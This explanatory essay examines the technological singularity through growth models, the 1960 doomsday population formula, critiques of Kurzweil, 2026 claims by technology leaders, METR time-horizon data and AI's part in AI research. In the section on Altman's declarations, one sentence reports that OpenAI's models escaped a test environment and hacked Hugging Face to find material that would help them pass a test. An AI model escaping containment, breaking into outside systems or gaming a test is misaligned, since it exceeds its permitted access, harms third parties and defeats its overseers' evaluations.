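t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

As long as f(A) stays above zero, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if this integral is finite. For the r = 2 example the integral is 4. For r = 1 it is infinite, because each of infinitely many doublings adds another 2.8 years. Any r above 1 gives a finite result, though perhaps a distant one. With r = 1.1 and the same starting values, the curve reaches infinity after 40 years. After four years it has reached only 2.87, against 2.72 for the exponential, and few measurements of intelligence are good enough to tell the two apart.

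The economists' equation does not cover a kind of growth that lies between these two cases. If f(A) = A log A, ability grows faster than any exponential, but the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at every date. Starting at 2 and counting in years, A is about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. Ord thinks this rule could be realistic if A were the number of AI researchers and the productivity of each rose slightly as their number grew, in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

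He later discovered that Kurzweil had proposed the same rule in 2003, for the same reason and because it avoids an infinity. Kurzweil wrote that it "is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. So Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, did not expect a mathematical singularity.

### The time one round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, an AI system working on its successor has to finish a design, a training run or a chip before the successor can take over. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time.

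Suppose each round takes six months and adds A² to A, the step-by-step counterpart of r = 2. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in two and a half years. But A never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This holds whatever rule sets the size of the improvements, and even if the rounds get shorter, provided they never fall below some minimum length.

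An infinity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a journey into infinitely many steps. Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on satisfy it, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. The only other requirement is that ability eventually passes every finite level, even if it does so slowly.

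Ord illustrates the difference with two extreme cases. In the first, generation times shrink as 1/n, where n is the round number, and there is no singularity even though every round multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01 and each round adds only 1/n to A, but A reaches infinity in about a hundred times the length of the first round.

He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. A system might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened generation times, settle into a faster exponential once they could not get any shorter, and eventually level off.

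Rising growth rates therefore would not show that a measure will become infinite. If it grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the one after, and so on, it would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date. Chance makes dates even harder to predict. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, an October 2026 paper that builds partly on Ord's work, models an intelligence explosion as a random process, so the result is a range of possible dates with probabilities attached.

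Ord does not mean any of this as reassurance. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's progress, and people would have a tenth of the usual time to respond.

### An infinity in the measure

Even growth that really approaches infinity may be less dramatic than it sounds. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of its tasks right, and its error rate then falls by one percentage point a month. It makes a mistake about once in 10 tasks at first, once in 20 after five months, and once in 100 after nine. The number of tasks per mistake after t months is 100/(10 − t), which becomes infinite at ten months. Over the same period, the system's reliability rises in a straight line from 90 to 100 per cent. Ord compares this infinity to the one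 at a black hole's horizon in Schwarzschild's formula, which came from the coordinates and not from the geometry.

He warns that the same could happen with the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in METR's tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

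Taking logarithms can turn an exponential into a straight line, but it does not remove a singularity, because when a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Chess programs, for example, have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, built from the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. The claim that intelligence is growing exponentially therefore depends on the scale chosen, and Ord sees no agreement on which scale is right.

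### The population formula of 1960

On 13 November 2026 the best-known growth formula with an infinity in it reached its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had asked whether human population grows differently from that of other species. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that people communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population is better at overcoming the hazards of nature and grows faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

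N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. In Ord's equation this corresponds to an r of about 2.01. The formula typically came within 7 per cent of the estimates.

For 1960, the term in brackets is 66.87. Raising it to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.79 billion people. The actual figures below come from the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*.

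| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.22 |

The formula's population figure was 8 per cent too low for 1960 and 12 per cent too high for 2000. For 2020 it was more than three times the real population. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" says that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but will be "squeezed to death". For the day before the population becomes infinite, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land.

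Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the doomsday they predicted for 13 November 2026 to happen. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way. In the same paper, von Foerster and his colleagues called for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the birth rate at about half its 1960 level. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to.

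The formula stopped fitting because, as Cohen told Gibbs, von Foerster did not allow for the possibility that "people might choose to have fewer children". Population grew fastest, in percentage terms, in about 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. The total stayed close to the formula for another two decades, partly because the formula had been giving slightly low figures, and the two curves crossed in about 1993. Since then births have fallen so far that the world is probably no longer replacing itself, according to an analysis described in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026). The total keeps rising because earlier, larger generations are still alive.

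Biology would have stopped the curve in any case. Under the formula, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and in 2020 the population would have had to double in about three and a half years. A baby takes several times as long to grow old enough to have children. Yakovenko (2025) argues similarly in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that growth of this kind has to stop accelerating when the pace of change becomes comparable to a human lifetime. This limit corresponds to the minimum generation time in Ord's argument, but here it applies to a process that was in fact hyperbolic for a while.

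Yakovenko plots one divided by the population, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. The data from 1700 to 2000 follow such a line, which would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 they bend away from it. He finds slower growth before 1700, so von Foerster's formula never described the whole of history. He also forecasts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That already looks too low, because the World Bank's figure for 2025 is only about 15 million below it and the population was growing by about 75 million a year.

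The dates vary widely with the data and the method. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, and interpreted it as a change to a new regime in which the infinity never happens. Yakovenko compared their fits for 2030, 2040 and 2050 and could not tell from population figures up to 2000 which was right. Since more than two centuries of fairly good census data leave a range of 20 years, the much rougher measures of machine intelligence cannot be expected to give a precise date.

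Some writers are more hopeful about the singularity. Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that the old acceleration came from a loop in which more people produced more technology and more technology supported more people. The loop broke when richer societies stopped turning their wealth into more people. AI might restore it by turning money directly into researchers. The causes of slower population growth would then not apply, since AI researchers would not need twenty years to grow up. But they would still need chips and training runs, and each new generation of these also takes time.

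### Dates taken from lists of milestones

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, described a different weakness in Kurzweil's milestone chart. The chart measures time backwards from the present, so its line always points to the date on which someone draws it. Suppose a historian lists turning points 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which form a straight line on logarithmic scales. A historian in 1900 who also listed more of the recent past would have drawn the same line, ending in 1900.

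Kelly makes the related point that no date on an exponential curve is special. On an ordinary graph, the point where the curve seems to shoot up after a long flat stretch depends on the graph's scale. A graph drawn ten years later shows the same shape, with the bend ten years further on.

Kurzweil only partly answers the first objection with his 15 lists. They make it unlikely that he chose the milestones to suit himself, but the compilers all lived at about the same time and remembered recent events best. He answers the second objection better by comparing the curve with a fixed level outside it, the computing power of a human brain, which he put at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. The date when the curve crosses that level does not depend on when the observer lives. This supports his date of 2029 better than his date of 2045, because a billionfold increase in intelligence is not a level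 found in nature.

Von Foerster's formula also avoids Kelly's objection, because it was based on population counts and its date did not depend on who did the calculation. Von Foerster and his two colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted their doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, thought Kurzweil had fitted the wrong curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected 13 sets of milestones and compared an exponential curve with a logistic one, which starts similarly but levels off at a ceiling. He preferred the logistic, both for its fit and because growth in nature runs into limits. On his curve, the world's rate of change had already reached its peak and would fall from then on.

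Something always resists growth, and even a very small resistance is enough to prevent a singularity. One contributor to the *comments on Vinge's Singularity* that Hanson collected wrote that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. In the r = 2 example, multiplying the speed of growth by (1 − A/1,000) slows growth by 1 per cent when A is 10 and by 10 per cent when A is 100, and stops it completely when A reaches 1,000.

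Ord accepts that something of this sort will probably happen, but replies that a model can still be useful over a limited range. In the example, A still grows a hundredfold before the resistance slows its growth by more than a tenth. The height of the ceiling matters in practice, but it is very hard to estimate from early data, because a logistic curve at a thousandth of its ceiling grows at 99.9 per cent of the exponential rate. Modis could place the ceiling only by assuming that his milestones were a fair record of cosmic complexity, and he inferred that the universe is roughly halfway through its life. The milestones came from lists of events that people thought important, which are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

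The Russian historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev used the same milestones but rejected both curves. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he found that Kurzweil's series fits a simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in about 2029. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gave a date of about 2027, almost the same as the date from von Foerster's population formula. Korotayev took the agreement as evidence of a real regularity in history. But he saw no reason to expect a huge acceleration at that point, and thought it more likely that the pace of global change would begin a long slowdown then.

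Population growth slowed well before the date, as Korotayev's reading would suggest. However, that is one case, and the reasons for the slowdown are specific to human families. The milestone series are also open to Kelly's objection. Korotayev estimated the date from the fit instead of fixing it at the present, but a list whose milestones get closer together towards the compiler's own time will tend to produce a date soon after it.

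### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained acceleration in self-improvement would be extraordinary, so its supporters need strong evidence, and that there are several reasons to expect that it won't happen. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Even if most of a research process speeds up, the slowest part holds back the rest. Physical resources run short. Large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in what computers can do.

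For the first of these, he relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that maintaining the steady rate of progress described by Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In Ord's account, diminishing returns do not settle the matter, because AI progress could also increase the supply of researchers. He considers a model in which

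r = 1 + λ − β

β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. λ measures how much extra research comes from adding researchers, and is below 1 if they get in one another's way. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and growth is faster than exponential even though ideas are getting harder to find. If β is 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

The Moore's law figures can even support the other side. Between 1971 and 2014, the period Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of components on a chip doubled about 21 times, an increase of more than two millionfold. An 18-fold rise in research effort sustained this. If the number of AI researchers rose in proportion to the power of the chips they ran on, it would grow far faster than the difficulty of the work. In the formula, β would be only about a fifth of λ, which puts r well above 1.

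This calculation assumes that research needs only researchers, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is strong here. A new generation of chips also needs factories, materials and tests, which take time however quickly the designers think. If nine-tenths of the work in Solomonoff's two-year round speeds up with the machines and one-tenth does not, no round can be shorter than about ten weeks. The rounds then no longer add up to a finite time, so computer speed does not become infinite at a finite date. Computers would still double in speed about every ten weeks, or about 32-fold a year, until they reached a physical limit.

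Thorstad's argument about computing power is harder to judge. He gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Ord's point about Elo applies here, because the same programs' odds of winning have improved exponentially. Neither scale shows how much a given gain in chess, or in anything else, would help a machine design its successor. Thorstad's conclusion that returns will diminish and Kurzweil's that they will accelerate both depend on that quantity, and there is no agreed way to measure it.

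## The claim that the singularity has begun

In 2025 and 2026, several heads of technology companies said that the singularity was beginning or had begun. Most of them meant that change was becoming too fast for people to follow, or that a long, gradual process was under way. Both claims are milder than Vinge's unknowable future or Solomonoff's infinite speed.

### The declarations

An early example of the claim came from Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer xAI. On 23 February 2025 he said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" (Klainerman 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). In January 2026 he said that "we have entered the singularity" (Kahn 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*).

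Sam Altman began his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the claim "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then described a world that had changed little so far. Robots did not walk the streets and people still died of disease, and he expected people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" along "one smooth curve", which looks vertical to anyone looking ahead and flat to anyone looking back. Altman offered this as reassurance, though Kevin Kelly had made the same point as an objection to Kurzweil.

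If the curve is smooth, it is unclear what horizon people had passed. Altman probably meant that a feedback loop had started. AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

In July 2026 Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. The episode came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find material that would help them complete the test.

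In August 2026, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity", though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". According to Primack and Lawler (2026), in *Scoop*, they meant a major inflection point in long-term trends. Their example was a marked rise in the rate at which people start companies, according to the Taiwanese news article *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026). The Collisons added that nobody could know exactly how AI would reshape the world, which is as close as any of these speakers came to the event-horizon thesis.

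Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon" to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) uses "singularity" to mean AI speeding up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. Clark says that convincing evidence of this had appeared during the year. He quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but his main message was a forecast that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years, and he urged his audience to prepare for it.

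Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. According to Kahn, Hassabis told a Stanford University podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity".

All of these speakers stand to gain if others believe them. Musk, Altman, Clark and Hassabis help run companies that sell AI. Stripe's customers include 88 per cent of the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading AI firms, and the Collisons cited the singularity as a reason to keep the company private. However, some of the speakers' evidence can be checked.

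### New companies and old theorems

As evidence, Stripe told Kahn that several of its own measures had jumped in January 2026 and stayed high. Atlas, a Stripe product that helps people set up companies in Delaware, handled more than twice as many incorporations as before. New sign-ups to Stripe rose by 50 per cent in a year, its largest rise so far. The median business that joined in 2026 also earned 50 per cent more than the median 2025 newcomer had at the same stage, so the extra companies were probably not just idle registrations.

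Part of this may be a change in how people organise work. Kahn cites an analysis of US census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found 20 per cent more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the formation of larger ones. The institute attributes the difference to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work and so let a founder manage without employees. If so, some of the new firms replace jobs that would have existed inside larger firms.

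Stripe's figures also show no sharp break for the company as a whole. Its payment volume grew by 34 per cent in 2025, and its revenue grew by 41 per cent in the first half of 2026. These are different measures, but they suggest that fast growth became somewhat faster. That fits the Collisons' modest definition of a singularity, but the spread of the internet would presumably fit it too.

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are more startling. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Klainerman reports that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more papers, written by an unreleased model, on over 370 open problems. They include work on the Riemann hypothesis,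 the Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which are also Millennium problems.

Clark's description already fits this one field. According to Kahn, mathematicians expect to spend months, perhaps years, working through and understanding the proofs, and some wonder what is left for them to do. The AI systems found the results faster than people can absorb them, although people can still follow each proof given enough time. The critics of Vinge in Hanson's 1998 discussion had argued that a slower mind would be able to follow a faster one in the same way.

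Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI, however. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This method works best where a computer can check success automatically, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes years to show, as in choosing a new direction for research.

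### AI's part in building AI

Good's intelligence explosion depends most on how much AI contributes to its own development. Clark told the IMF that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached this goal by September and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide when to release a system.

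The agents' abilities are very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Without help, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models).

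More code and more experiments need not mean faster progress. The best evidence that progress has sped up comes from METR, whose staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed people there. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, summarises the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, on an internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued.

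Cotra then worked out how much AI must be helping the researchers. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods, and automated research speeds up only the second. If the two had contributed equally, better methods would have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they would have to arrive 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.

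Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Finding methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is about ten times the labour, while Anthropic's staff, asked informally, said twelve.

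The tenfold gain in labour is enormous, but it only doubled the pace of progress. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on whether models twice as good supply enough extra labour to double the pace again. On the same assumptions, with equal contributions at the start, reaching four times the old pace would require methods to arrive seven times as fast and labour to grow 49-fold, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

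METR's figure is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and notes that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single jump and an otherwise steady pace. METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, so they deserve some weight, but outsiders cannot check how it reached them.

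A total's growth rate can also rise because its parts grow at different steady rates, without growth feeding on itself. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. If neither company's rate changes, the combined rate will level off near tenfold.

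### Trends and forecasts

The event-horizon thesis holds that people cannot predict what happens once minds that surpass theirs exist, so if such minds already exist, recent forecasts should be failing. The growth-curve view treats the singularity as a stretch of a growth curve, in which case the trends should continue.

METR's time horizons offer the clearest test. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, fits a curve to the agent's success rate, and finds the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. This length measures difficulty by how long people take, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a two-hour task.

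In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave three growth rates, each for a trend starting at a different date. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A forecaster could have extended any of the three trends from that estimate.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Horizon after one more year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
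| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours |

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, which is between the first two forecasts. The comparison is rough, because METR had meanwhile added longer and more open-ended tasks, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 could have been too high or too low by a factor of two. Still, a forecaster who simply extended the trend in a straight line would have come reasonably close, in a year when the leaders of several companies declared that the singularity had arrived.

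Kinniment and colleagues put the new doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. This is much shorter than the seven months METR first reported, but longer than the 89 days it found for 2024 and 2025. If growth were hyperbolic, the doubling time would have kept shrinking. METR had also found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect how quickly they double. But if METR tended to give the harder tasks to more skilled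 people, the doubling time would be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler could not test for that.

A straight line on METR's chart does not show that ability grows steadily either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are scarcely harder than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the first increase between 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when the leading model reached an hour. Some of the apparent speed of those two years may thus come from the unit of measurement, a version of the problem with scales that Ord warned about.

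The trend may not carry over well to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about agents at work inside the two companies. He used the length of task at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the same models, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam put OpenAI's figure at only about 12 minutes and found that it grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

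Critics have told Naam that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of the others. Neither point seems likely to account for a factor of 33. METR explains the gap better by noting that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier work. Much of the problem is reliability. OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, but they finish four out of five only when the tasks are very short.

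This may help explain why the economy has changed so little. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), suggests that the gains shrink between writing code and getting software to users. AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and people did not download correspondingly more software. If the singularity means that technology is changing life faster than people can follow, the evidence for it so far is much stronger inside the laboratory than outside.

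Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly strong arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. The best model that month, GPT-5, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. For 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. METR then found a factor of about 2 at Anthropic, which was more than its own staff had expected. Altman's prediction was vaguer but more accurate. He wrote in 2025 that the next year would probably bring systems capable of "novel insights", and the mathematical results support this. It is too early to check his suggestion that useful robots might arrive in 2027.

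These errors are by factors of two to four, the sort people make about any fast-moving technology, and Greenblatt's first one came before most of the declarations. They don't look like evidence of a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. However, the trends did not indicate that the Navier–Stokes problem would be solved in September 2026. This is the pattern Arbital described for chess, where a spectator can expect the stronger player to win without being able to predict the moves.

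A defender of the event-horizon thesis can reply that it applies only once minds more intelligent than people exist, and that none does yet. METR's results on judgement support the second point. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But if this reply is right, no one has passed the horizon, which is incompatible with Altman's 2025 claim if he meant "event horizon" in Vinge's sense.

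Many forecasters also think that such minds are a long way off. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May on when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, expected it in 2047. The panel answered before the mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic, and might give earlier dates now.

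The range of dates that Vinge gave in 1993 for the arrival of a greater-than-human mind ends in 2030, four years from now. The panel's milestone is more demanding than his, because a machine could surpass humans in most respects and still do worse than a good professional in a few occupations. If Vinge is right, he will have predicted the date 37 years ahead from the improvement of hardware, which would be a remarkable success for the growth-curve method.

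### Improvement under human direction

Klainerman, a mathematician who works on the stability of black holes, accepts that AI has achieved a great deal but argues that none of it amounts to the process Good and Vinge described. He points out that "self-improvement" covers very different things. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, inside a framework people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming benchmarks, and some changes also make it better at finding further changes. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests new algorithms, including some for training the language model it runs on. Each system improves particular components towards goals people have set. Klainerman calls this "radically different" from a process that sustains its own improvement with no input except computing resources, power and data.

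Klainerman compares the problem to making life in the laboratory. For seventy years scientists have tried to build a self-replicating system out of ordinary chemicals. They have made many of the parts, but nobody has got them to sustain one another. Reactions that work in isolation can fail when combined. In one experiment on making lipids, the fatty molecules of cell membranes, adding another compound sharply reduced the yield. Klainerman expects a similar difficulty in combining separate improvements in AI into a system that runs by itself.

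The two cases are very different, though, because a half-automated research process helps people automate the rest, whereas half a cell does not help a chemist make the other half. METR's findings at Anthropic concern this kind of partial automation. People still direct the work there, but progress has roughly doubled in pace. That is enough to meet Clark's definition of the singularity, which is based on the speed of progress and does not require the absence of people.

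An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop that strengthens with each cycle. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks this loop into three steps. Better models do more of the labour of research, more labour produces more research in total, and more research produces better models. He concluded from METR's report that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments has not held progress back yet but still might. The third also looked a little stronger, since some recent progress came from models becoming easier to improve. Davidson now expects AI to take over all AI research sooner than he previously did, but regards an explosion after that as "far from inevitable".

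Klainerman also questions whether training can produce fundamentally new ideas. Developers train AI systems towards a measurable objective, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and he asks what objective could have led anyone to calculus or quantum mechanics. "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" he writes. The gradient is the direction in which training adjusts a model to improve its score. He expects that major advances in AI will need fundamentally new ideas, and that people will keep supplying them for the foreseeable future.

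The human mind is the obvious counterexample. Natural selection favored only survival and reproduction, yet it produced brains that discovered general relativity. A simple objective can therefore produce a mind that invents new concepts, although this took a very long time and Klainerman doubts that the mind is wholly physical. It is also unclear how many new concepts an improvement loop needs. The gains METR measured came within one broad approach, training large neural networks. If that approach stops producing gains, Klainerman's question will become pressing, and nobody knows when that will happen.

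His argument about judgement is better supported. The models METR tested did worst at deciding what was worth doing, and OpenAI says its people still do this part of research. If AI never learns to do it, human judgement will be a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. That would limit the speed of research, but research could still be far faster than it is today.

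## The objection that the metaphor misleads or means nothing

Musk, Altman and Clark all used the phrase "event horizon" for the present state of AI. Vinge's 1983 column had compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which has different properties from the event horizon. Several scientists and philosophers think neither comparison holds, and one philosopher argues that people should give up the concept of a technological singularity.

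### The turning point compared with a black hole

Vinge described the centre of a black hole as impossible to see into, but the horizon is what stops outsiders from seeing in. The essay *The Singularity is Nonsense* complains that descriptions of the technological singularity waver between the centre and the horizon.

The centre of a black hole suits Vinge's reasoning better than the horizon does. He thought that existing models of society would fail once superhuman minds made the decisions, and physicists' models fail at the centre. But he described the failure as an inability to see ahead, which makes people think of the horizon.

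The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder objected to several such comparisons in *What is a singularity?* (Backreaction, 2014). She had read that people cannot see beyond the technological singularity, just as they cannot see beyond an event horizon. She answered that there is no singularity at the horizon and that predictability does not break down there. Only those who stay outside cannot see in, she wrote, while anyone who jumps in will see and then die.

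The worst mismatch is that a black hole's horizon hides things from those who stay outside, but nobody stays outside human history. If the world passes a turning point, the people alive at the time will find out what lies beyond it. People today cannot know what the 2040s will be like, but that would be true without a singularity. The comparison works only for a divided society like the one Brand feared, in which some people go ahead and the rest lose sight of them.

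One of Hossenfelder's readers suggested a better version of the metaphor. The reader wrote that, strictly, the singularity is "a disaster waiting for us in the future" for anyone who has fallen into a black hole, rather than something at its centre. Hossenfelder replied that the singularity lies at radius zero, which is as good a definition of a centre as any. Both descriptions are reasonable, because inside the horizon a smaller radius also means a later time. The centre is therefore more like a historical event than it first appears, and the traveller can't see it in advance because no light from it arrives beforehand. However, a traveller who knows the black hole's mass can calculate the latest possible time of arrival, while nobody can calculate this for a technological singularity.

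The metaphor works well for irreversibility, because nothing that crosses a black hole's horizon can return. People might pass a point after which they could no longer stop or reverse the development of AI, and that day might seem like any other, just as nothing in an astronaut's surroundings marks the horizon. Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that people inside a great transition never notice it. He imagines a caveman announcing to others round a fire that they are all talking, with words. Kelly says that this could never have happened, because language developed continuously and people could recognise the change only afterwards.

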